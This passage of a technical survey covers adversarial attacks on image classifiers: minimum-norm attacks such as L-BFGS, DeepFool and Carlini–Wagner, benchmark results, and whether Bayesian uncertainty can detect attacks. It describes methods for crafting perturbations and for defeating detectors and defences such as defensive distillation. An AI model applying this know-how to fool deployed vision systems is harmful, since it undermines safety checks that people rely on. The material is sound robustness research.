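Pang and colleagues' network has an accuracy under attack of either 89% or 0% with the same search algorithm, depending only on the attack's loss. Three of the four attacks do nearly equally well on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, as one would expect without masking.

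Across 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. In the exception, the accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the reported result, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable single attack. It was at most 12 points behind the best one on any network, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

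Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its four attacks are fixed, so a designer can, deliberately or not, build a defence that resists only those four. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaces the hand-picked combination with one that an algorithm assembles from the same kinds of attack. More often, testers address the problem by designing an *adaptive attack* for the particular defence.

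### Robust accuracies in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard lists two robust accuracies for each model, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest attack reported. It accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. The ban on randomness also excludes Monte Carlo dropout and any Bayesian neural network that samples its weights for each prediction.

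In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a very large network from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius.

The second-place entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack figure, 75.28%. It is a robust network modified to suppress small variations of its internal features around their mean. An adaptive attack that combined Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The gradient is zero where the function flattens these variations, which would explain why a smooth substitute on the backward pass helped. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the same kind of attack lowered another MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25%.

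*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another MeanSparse model as the top entry for ImageNet at 4/255, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone and, given MeanSparse's results on the two smaller datasets, may well be a point or two too high. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the only ImageNet network at this radius had 27.6% robust accuracy.

Bunzel's main criticism is that the leaderboards don't show how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust. They list each model's clean accuracy but not that of an undefended model, so a reader can't tell whether a model with 84% has lost two points or ten. He added this comparison for all 186 models on four of the leaderboards. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 41 robust models could be compared with a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training. They were on average 7.9 points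 less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, the average gap was 8.5 points across all 30 models.

He also reports larger gaps, of 12.0 and 17.9 points, between the robust models and the best ordinary classifier on each dataset. Comparing models of the same architecture is a fairer way to measure the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best classifiers also differ in design and sometimes in training data. Still, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

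When Bunzel compiled his figures in July 2026, the newest model on the benchmark dated from 2024, and its image datasets had not changed for years. The top scores may therefore be due as much to a lack of new submissions as to a limit on what defences can achieve.

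## Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

A *minimum-norm attack* looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the most harmful one within a fixed radius. The length it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. An attacker who only minimises distance ends up just across a decision boundary, where two classes are nearly tied and the confidence is at most about 50%. Causing a confident mistake requires a longer perturbation.

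### Penalising distance: the L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest $L_2$ perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen target class $t$. A label changes abruptly, which leaves an optimiser no gradient to follow, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta\ c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2+L(x+\delta,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

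Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class, and $c$ sets the weight on distance. For each value of $c$, the 2013 paper uses box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel within bounds. A line search over $c$ then looks for the best compromise between distance and loss. The paper describes this as a search for the smallest $c$ that reaches the target, which seems to be a slip. A small $c$ penalises distance only lightly, so the closest adversarial example should come from the largest $c$ that still reaches it.

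The method would be exact for a convex loss, but it is only approximate for neural networks. Across six MNIST models, the perturbations needed to reduce accuracy to 0% had average $L_2$ lengths between 1.6 and 3.9.

### Changing few pixels: the saliency-map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced an attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Instead of the gradient of a loss, it uses the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. In the version that Carlini and Wagner describe, the attacker computes two numbers for each pair of pixels $p$ and $q$:

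$$\alpha_{pq}=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i},\qquad \beta_{pq}=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

For each pair of pixels, let $\alpha$ be the pair's effect on the target class $t$ and $\beta$ its effect on all the other classes together. Among pairs with $\alpha>0$ and $\beta<0$, the attacker picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$, moves both pixels to the end of their range, and repeats until the label becomes $t$ or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

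For example, a pair with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=-1$ scores 3, and a pair with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-2$ scores 4, so the attacker chooses the second. A pair with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=1$ has the largest effect on the target but is excluded because it also raises the other classes' combined output.

The search over pairs takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take about $2^{36}$ operations on a 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet image, and they counted the attack as a failure on that dataset.

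### DeepFool and the distance to a boundary

For a linear classifier, no search is necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a two-class model $g(x)=w^\top x+b$ whose sign decides the class. A perturbation reaches the boundary $g=0$ when $w^\top\delta=-g(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top\delta|$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so

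$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \ge\ \frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2},\qquad \delta^*=-\frac{g(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

The perturbation $\delta^*$ lies along $w$ and attains the bound, so the fraction on the left is the exact distance to the boundary. For the $L_\infty$ norm, the distance is $|g(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_1$. In the four-feature FGSM example above, the logit is 1, so the input is 0.37 from the boundary in $L_2$ and 0.2 in $L_\infty$. The $L_\infty$ distance agrees with the result that FGSM flipped the label at a radius of 0.25 but not at 0.1.

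Multiplying $g$ by a constant multiplies $w$ by the same constant and leaves the distance unchanged. Temperature scaling can therefore greatly raise or lower a network's confidence without changing any image's distance to a boundary.

With several classes, the predicted class $k_0$ has a boundary with each of the others. The distance to the boundary with class $k$ is

$$d_k=\frac{|z_k(x)-z_{k_0}(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_k(x)-\nabla z_{k_0}(x)\rVert_2},$$

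and the attacker steps towards the class with the smallest $d_k$. In a deep network the formula holds only approximately, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients after each step and continues until the label changes.

Suppose a classifier has two input values, both 0.5, and predicts class A.

| Other class | Amount by which its logit trails A | Difference of gradients | Length of that difference | Distance |
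|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.5 | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.30 |

Class B has the second-highest logit, but the boundary with C is closer. The first step is $\frac{1.5}{25}(3,-4)=(0.18,-0.24)$, which moves the input to (0.68, 0.26). If the network were linear, A and C would now be tied.

Suppose instead that C's logit minus A's is $-1.5+3\delta_1-4\delta_2-5\delta_1^2$. After the first step, C's logit is still 0.16 below A's, and the difference of gradients is now (1.2, −4). A second step of (0.011, −0.037) brings the input almost exactly to the boundary, with a total length of 0.337. The nearest point on the curved boundary is 0.326 away, so this length overestimates the distance by about 3%. DeepFool finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy procedure is not guaranteed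 to find the smallest perturbation.

They compared it with the L-BFGS attack and FGSM. The table gives the average $L_2$ length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's length, and the time per image. The ImageNet timings come from a graphics card and the others from a laptop.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 0.11 s | 0.25, over 4 s | 1.0, 0.02 s |
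| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1.1 s | 0.024, over 50 s | 0.12, 0.18 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019, 0.8 s | – | 0.047, 0.08 s |

DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM used the same radius for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, and the $L_2$ norm penalises an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. In the $L_\infty$ norm, FGSM's perturbations on the CIFAR-10 network were three times as long as DeepFool's, compared with five times in the $L_2$ norm.

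An attacker using DeepFool also cannot choose which wrong class the classifier predicts, a practical limit that Papernot and colleagues point out in their report on the CleverHans library.

### The Carlini–Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and tested its parts one by one. Their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is small when the network predicts the target class. The constant now multiplies the misclassification term, so the attacker wants the smallest $c$ that works. Of seven candidates for $f$, the best was based on the difference between logits:

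$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa=0$, this term falls until the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and then stays at zero. After that, the optimiser can reduce the objective only by shrinking the perturbation.

The choice of $f$ strongly affected the results. On MNIST with random target classes, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% longer, and three losses computed from softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images. Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient of a softmax probability averages about $2^{-20}$ at the original image but about $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example, where the distance term then has little effect on the optimisation.

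To keep pixels valid, the attack uses a change of variables:

$$x_i+\delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big).$$

The optimiser adjusts $w$, which can be any real number. A value of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a value of 2 gives 0.98, and no value gives a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping after each step, as PGD does, produced perturbations of almost the same length as this method did. However, clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from step to step, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner preferred for its speed.

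The last part is a binary search over $c$. In the DeepFool example above, if the network were linear, the minimum for a small $c$ would lie at $\delta=\frac c2(3,-4)$. When $c=0.12$, this reaches the boundary at the same point as DeepFool's first step, and a smaller $c$ fails. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations got longer as $c$ grew. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image and ran 10,000 Adam steps for each.

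The other two norms need workarounds because their gradients are uninformative.

- For $L_0$, the attacker runs the $L_2$ attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, restores it to its original value and excludes it from further changes. This repeats until the $L_2$ attack fails. The saliency-map attack works the other way, adding pixels to an empty set. With random targets on MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 16 pixels on average and the better saliency-map variant 45.
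- For $L_\infty$, the gradient of the norm affects only the largest change, so the optimiser can oscillate between two pixels. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$, and lowers $\tau$ by a tenth whenever all changes fit below it.

The next table gives average $L_2$ lengths from Carlini and Wagner's tests on undefended networks.

| Data | DeepFool, any wrong class | Carlini–Wagner, any wrong class | Carlini–Wagner, random target |
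|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The CIFAR-10 average of 0.17 is about a third of the now customary $L_2$ radius of 0.5. The attacks found shorter perturbations than earlier ones but were typically 10 to 100 times slower. The $L_\infty$ attack did not always find smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with any wrong class allowed, its perturbations averaged 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for repeated sign steps.

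### The margin parameter

The parameter $\kappa$ adds a goal for confidence to the goal for the label. With $\kappa>0$, the loss keeps falling after the label has changed, until the target logit leads every other logit by $\kappa$. For $K$ classes this guarantees a confidence of at least

$$p_t\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}.$$

If the target class initially trails by $G$ logits and the difference of gradients has length $a$, the linear approximation gives a perturbation of length $(G+\kappa)/a$ for a margin of $\kappa$. Each additional unit of margin therefore adds $1/a$ to the length. The table shows an invented case with ten classes, $G=5$ and $a=20$.

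| Margin $\kappa$ | $L_2$ length | Confidence is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 99.96% |

In this case, the perturbation needed for a confident error is twice as long as the one needed only to change the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off between confident misclassification and small perturbations for gradient attacks in general.

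Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa=0$ for their main results and used larger margins to make adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly with $\kappa$ and approached 100% at a margin of about 20. A larger margin also makes the misclassification more confident, which can get the example past a system that rejects inputs it is unsure about.

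Logit margins are not comparable across networks. If one network's logits are 100 times as large as another's, reaching a margin of 5 in the first network takes almost no extra perturbation.

### Defensive distillation

Logits of that size caused a well-known false success. *Defensive distillation*, another proposal by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, trains a first network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, then uses that network's output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same architecture. The second network also trains at temperature $T$ but runs at temperature 1. This reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

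Carlini and Wagner showed that the second network learns logits about $T$ times larger to compensate for the division by $T$. At $T=100$, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Without the division, the softmax saturates and its gradient rounds to zero, so L-BFGS and DeepFool failed. L-BFGS worked when the logits were divided by $T$ again or when it used the logit-based loss. The division did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

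All three Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on every image. In the original MNIST experiments, the attack success rate had fallen from 91% at distillation temperature $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$. With the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack, the average length of the perturbations had practically no correlation with $T$ (−0.05). Examples built on an ordinary network with $\kappa=40$ always transferred to a distilled one.

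Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value, though it helped a little on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ length of the perturbation for random targets rose there from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still small, and the defence had mainly made the network more confident. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites this as an example of the arms race between attacks and defences, because distillation went from the leading defence to a broken one within a year.

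### Faster attacks in current use

Two newer minimum-norm attacks avoid the search over $c$, so each needs one run instead of the repeated optimisations of L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner. *Decoupled Direction and Norm* (DDN) takes only the direction of each step from the gradient and adjusts the length of the perturbation separately, shrinking it slightly after each success and extending it after each failure. *Fast Minimum-Norm* (FMN) applies a similar idea to several norms.

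Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, they recorded the shortest perturbation that any attack found. An attack's *optimality* is 100% if it matches that length on every image, and falls as its perturbations get longer. They ran fixed-radius attacks with an added search for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five networks. PDPGD stands for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, another minimum-norm method.

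| Norm | Attack | Optimality | Run time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero | 98.4% | 292 |
| $L_0$ | FMN | 85.3% | 279 |
| $L_2$ | DDN | 92.9% | 278 |
| $L_2$ | Auto-PGD with radius search | 92.9% | 709 |
| $L_2$ | FMN | 90.8% | 275 |
| $L_2$ | DeepFool | 40.6% | 21 |
| $L_\infty$ | Targeted Auto-PGD with radius search | 97.6% | 626 |
| $L_\infty$ | PDPGD | 90.8% | 285 |
| $L_\infty$ | Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% | 2,314 |
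| $L_\infty$ | DeepFool | 46.8% | 64 |

In $L_2$, DDN matches Auto-PGD in well under half the time. DeepFool is thirteen times faster than DDN, but its perturbations are much too large for a serious estimate of robustness. Carlini–Wagner does poorly in $L_\infty$ partly because of the limit on passes, since most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$. The $L_2$ version of Carlini–Wagner ranks among neither the five best attacks nor the five worst.

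An attack's implementation can matter as much as its algorithm. Auto-PGD in the $L_1$ norm scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library, where the default of five restarts used up the allowed passes.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several such attacks and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. Their pool contains DDN, FMN, σ-zero, PDPGD and three others, including a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that sets its first radius from an estimate of the distance to the boundary. An algorithm then decides how many passes each attack gets. The resulting $L_2$ combination leaves out DDN, probably because the other attacks already do well on the images where DDN does.

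The $L_2$ version with 4,000 passes equalled or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 robust networks that were not used to choose the combinations, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes for a single radius. In $L_\infty$, a version with 12,000 passes equalled or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13, but its lead was always less than one percentage point. The scoring somewhat favours the new combinations, because it measures optimality against the best results from their own pool of attacks and reconstructs AutoAttack's curve by interpolating between about ten radii.

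Scionis and colleagues also found that the choice of radius affects how defences rank. When they varied AutoAttack's radius under $L_2$, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Both benchmarks score an attack by distance alone, so a near tie between two classes counts as much as a confident mistake.

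## Does uncertainty rise when the label is attacked?

A wrong label does less damage if the model's uncertainty is high, because the system can then hand the image to a person. The first researchers to test uncertainty estimates with adversarial attacks checked whether uncertainty rose under attack. They ran an ordinary label attack, usually FGSM, and recorded the model's uncertainty along with its accuracy. Such an attack is designed only to change the label, so a good uncertainty estimate should rise.

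### Entropy curves under FGSM

Louizos and Welling (2017) and Li and Gal (2017) plotted accuracy and entropy against the FGSM radius for different kinds of Bayesian network. Ideally, entropy rises as accuracy falls. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) list several early studies of this type and say those studies found notable differences in uncertainty on adversarial examples.

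A rising curve means that a system that rejects high-entropy predictions would reject more of the attacked images at those radii, but it is weak evidence of anything more. The four-feature logistic regression used above to illustrate FGSM also produces a rising curve, even though it has one fixed set of weights and its mutual information is therefore always zero.

| Radius | Logit | Probability of the true class | Label | Entropy |
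|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | correct | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | correct | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | tie | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 | wrong | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | wrong | 0.47 |

Entropy rises until the input reaches the decision boundary and then falls. At an attack radius of 0.4, the label is wrong and entropy has returned to its starting value. At 0.5, entropy is lower than it was for the correct label. A curve that is still rising may only mean that the attack has not moved the input far past the boundary, which is common with FGSM because a single step on a deep network often overshoots. Averaging over a test set can hide the peak, since some images are still approaching the boundary while others are well beyond it.

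The curves also don't include natural images that are hard to classify. A detector has to tell an attacked digit from a badly written one, and the prediction for the badly written one may have just as much entropy.

### The case for detection

The argument for using uncertainty to detect attacks is that adversarial examples lie away from the training data, where epistemic uncertainty is high. If both claims are true, high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to suspect an attack, and the defender can build the detector without any examples of attacks.

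Theory gives a reason to expect adversarial examples to lie away from the data. Natural images fill only a thin part, called the *data manifold*, of the space of possible pixel values. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that if a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, moving along it cannot raise the loss, so a gradient attack has to leave the manifold. Real classifiers only come close to zero loss everywhere on the manifold.

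Measurements are less encouraging. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten proposed detectors. One recognised adversarial MNIST digits by their unusual principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in real digits and slightly above zero after an attack. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the components showed no detectable difference. Another detector estimated how densely training images of the predicted class cluster around an input in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image got a higher density score than the original 80% of the time, so by this measure most attacks had not moved the image away from the training data. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations contain patterns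 which also predict the class of real images.

The argument also holds only if the attack does not itself lower the uncertainty. An attack that makes the average prediction nearly certain also drives mutual information to nearly zero. With two classes, a strong label attack does this automatically, because the other class gains all the probability that the true class loses. With ten classes, an untargeted attack could in principle leave the probability spread over the nine wrong classes, whereas a targeted attack concentrates it on the target class.

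### Mutual information, entropy and dropout

Smith and Gal tested the uncertainty measures on unattacked images made by blending pairs of MNIST digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives a double exposure, which looks like nothing in the training data. Averaging their codes from an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, gives a plausible digit of ambiguous class. Over 3,000 random pairs, entropy was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information peaked for the double exposures and stayed roughly flat for the ambiguous digits. Mutual information should therefore separate attacked images from unattacked ones better, because an entropy detector would raise false alarms about the ambiguous digits.

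Mutual information depends on how well the sampled models represent the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. Smith and Gal mapped dropout's uncertainty on MNIST and found gaps, including points far from any digit where the network is very confident. One of these points corresponds to a meaningless image that the network labels as a 2. They suspect that dropout covers only one peak of the posterior and that attacks exploit the resulting gaps. A small ensemble of dropout networks, each trained from different initial weights, filled in some of the gaps.

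They then tried to detect actual attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. The classifier was a large pretrained network with dropout before its new final layer. They ran each image through it 20 times. The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The table shows its AUROC at a radius of 5/255.

| Attack | Entropy without dropout | Entropy with dropout | Mutual information |
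|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 32% | 7% | 73% |
| Iterative with momentum | 35% | 5% | 66% |
| FGSM | 44% | 43% | 56% |

An AUROC of 7% means that the adversarial image had the lower entropy in about 93 of 100 random pairs. The attack had lowered entropy, as one would expect with two classes. Mutual information did better than chance, but its AUROC of 73% means that it still put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, and it was close to useless against FGSM. Smith and Gal wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own results every attack changed the label more often with dropout than without it. For the basic iterative method at this radius, the rates were 90% with dropout and 76% without.

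Even the 73% is doubtful. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the published code and found three errors.

- The batch-normalisation layers were still in training mode, in which they rescale each image using statistics of the whole batch. The code ran clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so the detector could pick up which group an image belonged to.
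- The code clipped the noisy images to a range from 0 to 1 although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This left them all looking much alike, with very low epistemic uncertainty. They counted as harmless inputs, so they made the detector look good.
- The attack applied the softmax twice. With two classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.73 and a probability of 0 into 0.27, which flattens the loss and weakens the attack.

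After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised the accuracy on the rest, and mutual information did no better than entropy. They did not recompute the AUROC of 73%. The clipping error may also have distorted the entropy columns.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

One of the ten detectors in the 2017 study, proposed earlier that year by Feinman and colleagues, measured the variance of the network's output over 30 dropout passes. Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST (FGSM and the saliency-map attack), with fewer than 1% false alarms. It still caught a stronger attack, computed without regard to the detector, 75% of the time on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An attack that took the detector into account succeeded 98% of the time. The sentence reporting this last figure doesn't specify a dataset,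 though later papers sometimes attach it to one.

The detector did make attacks harder. On MNIST, the average $L_2$ length of a successful perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still too small for people to notice. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only defence they evaluated that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

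Grosse and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that gives a confidence above 0.95 in the wrong class, with uncertainty no higher than for the original input. The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network is too irregular for this search, so they used a *Gaussian process classifier*, a smoother Bayesian model that compares each input with the training examples. The two-class tasks were spam filtering, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items.

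The search succeeded on every input, although the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. The limit on uncertainty barely increased the perturbation size. The average size rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s against 8s and stayed at 0.053 for 1s against 9s.

Grosse and colleagues then tested the examples on a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to make them. The network misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Examples computed on an ordinary network instead produced high uncertainty on the mistakes, as the detection argument predicts. Early tests used examples of this second type or plain FGSM, which may explain their good results. Grosse and colleagues report the uncertainties only as histograms and trained the Gaussian process on small datasets, so the study shows that adversarial examples with high confidence and low uncertainty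 exist and transfer, but not how often they would pass a given threshold.

### Would an ideal Bayesian network resist?

If dropout fails because it is a crude approximation to Bayesian inference, a better approximation might succeed. In 2018, Gal and Smith derived conditions under which an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. Bortolussi and colleagues object that nobody knows how to check these conditions in practice, because doing so requires confirming that the network is invariant under all the symmetries of the data.

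Their own argument, which extends a 2020 paper by Carbone and others in the group, is that averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients. Suppose every training input has $x_2=0$ and the correct output is $x_1$. The models $x_1+3x_2$ and $x_1-3x_2$ both fit the data perfectly, because the data don't constrain the slope in the $x_2$ direction. An attacker can greatly change either model's output by changing $x_2$, but this has no effect on the average of the two models, which is $x_1$.

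For the general case they use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training points $x_i$. If the similarity is some function $g$ of the inner product, the average and its slope in a direction $v$ are

$$m(x)=\sum_i a_i\,g(x^\top x_i),\qquad v^\top\nabla m(x)=\sum_i a_i\,g'(x^\top x_i)\,v^\top x_i.$$

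When the training data lie in a linear subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v^\top x_i$ is zero, so the slope along $v$ is zero. If the loss is also zero on the subspace, any slope along the subspace is zero too, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

The theorem assumes infinite width, an exact posterior and data in a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately for curved manifolds if only nearby training points influence a prediction. The similarity functions of real networks also depend on the length of $x$, and for these the slope is zero only at points on the subspace. PGD starts from a random point in the ball, which will normally lie off the subspace. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a very small gradient can guide it, as Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge. They also stress that the average is flat even though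 the individual networks still have slopes. The networks therefore disagree once the input leaves the data, and a detector would measure that disagreement.

Experiments on networks with one hidden layer of 512 units supported the theorem. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD failed on 33% of images for an ordinarily trained network and on 86% for a Bayesian one. The Bayesian network was less accurate on clean images, at 91% compared with 98%.

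Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theorem. Some logits in the published models were so large that the gradients became zero, and the code applied the softmax twice. It also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. If one network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, averaging the losses weights the gradient of the second network's probability 90 times as heavily as the first's, even though the second network is already fooled.

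With these faults corrected, accuracy under PGD on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for the most exactly trained Bayesian network, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for an approximation that needs less computation. The experiment at radius 0.1 is a different test, but Bortolussi and colleagues describe an attack there that averages gradients in the same way, so its 86% is probably too high.

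A third claim failed for similar reasons. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks robust. To evaluate it, they took gradients from a single randomly sampled network and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, even though pixel values only run from 0 to 1. At a radius of 0.16, accuracy under PGD fell from 11.4% in the original setting to 4.2% after the corrections.

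### New tests of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, using four ways of approximating the posterior:

- *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws samples that would be exact if it ran for ever. It is the accepted standard but works only for small networks, here one with about 100,000 parameters.
- *Parameter-space variational inference* (PSVI) gives every weight its own independent normal distribution.
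- *Function-space variational inference* (FSVI) fits the distribution over the network's outputs instead, and was the best approximate method at the time.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* was the fourth.

The attacker had full access. The radii were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps, using ten posterior samples at each step.

Classification was the simplest of the three tasks. PGD reduced the accuracy of all the small four-layer MNIST networks, Bayesian or not, from over 99% to about 1% or less. On CIFAR-10 the Bayesian networks kept 4% to 5% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network. The Bayesian networks had no clear advantage at smaller radii either.

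The other two tasks were detection tasks, in which the system rejects the predictions with the highest entropy. To test adversarial example detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and averaged the accuracy on the accepted images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. They used FGSM, PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+, which first changes the label and then lowers the entropy. In the third task, *semantic shift detection*, half the images came from another dataset, and accepting any of them counted as an error. The attack perturbed only these images, to make the network more certain about them.

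Random rejection scores 50% in both detection tasks. For a perfectly accurate classifier, the best and worst possible scores are about 84.7% and 15.3%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right if accuracy changed linearly as the system rejects more images, but accuracy is a ratio and does not change linearly.

| Data | Method | Adversarial examples, FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | Foreign images, no attack | Foreign images, PGD |
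|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 | 83.92 | 47.16 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 | 83.88 | 20.01 |
| MNIST | PSVI | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 | 83.92 | 18.03 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 | 84.10 | 15.45 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.22 | 47.73 | 41.30 | 77.57 | 45.14 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.31 | 31.92 | 28.89 | 77.14 | 21.40 |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 62.03 | 30.68 | 24.92 | 75.26 | 16.81 |
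| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.59 | 30.94 | 24.17 | 76.75 | 15.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 | 77.51 | 15.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 82.38 | 19.78 | 19.89 | 79.16 | 15.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 | 80.54 | 15.24 |

Some FGSM scores exceed 84.7% because FGSM leaves many of the attacked images correctly classified.

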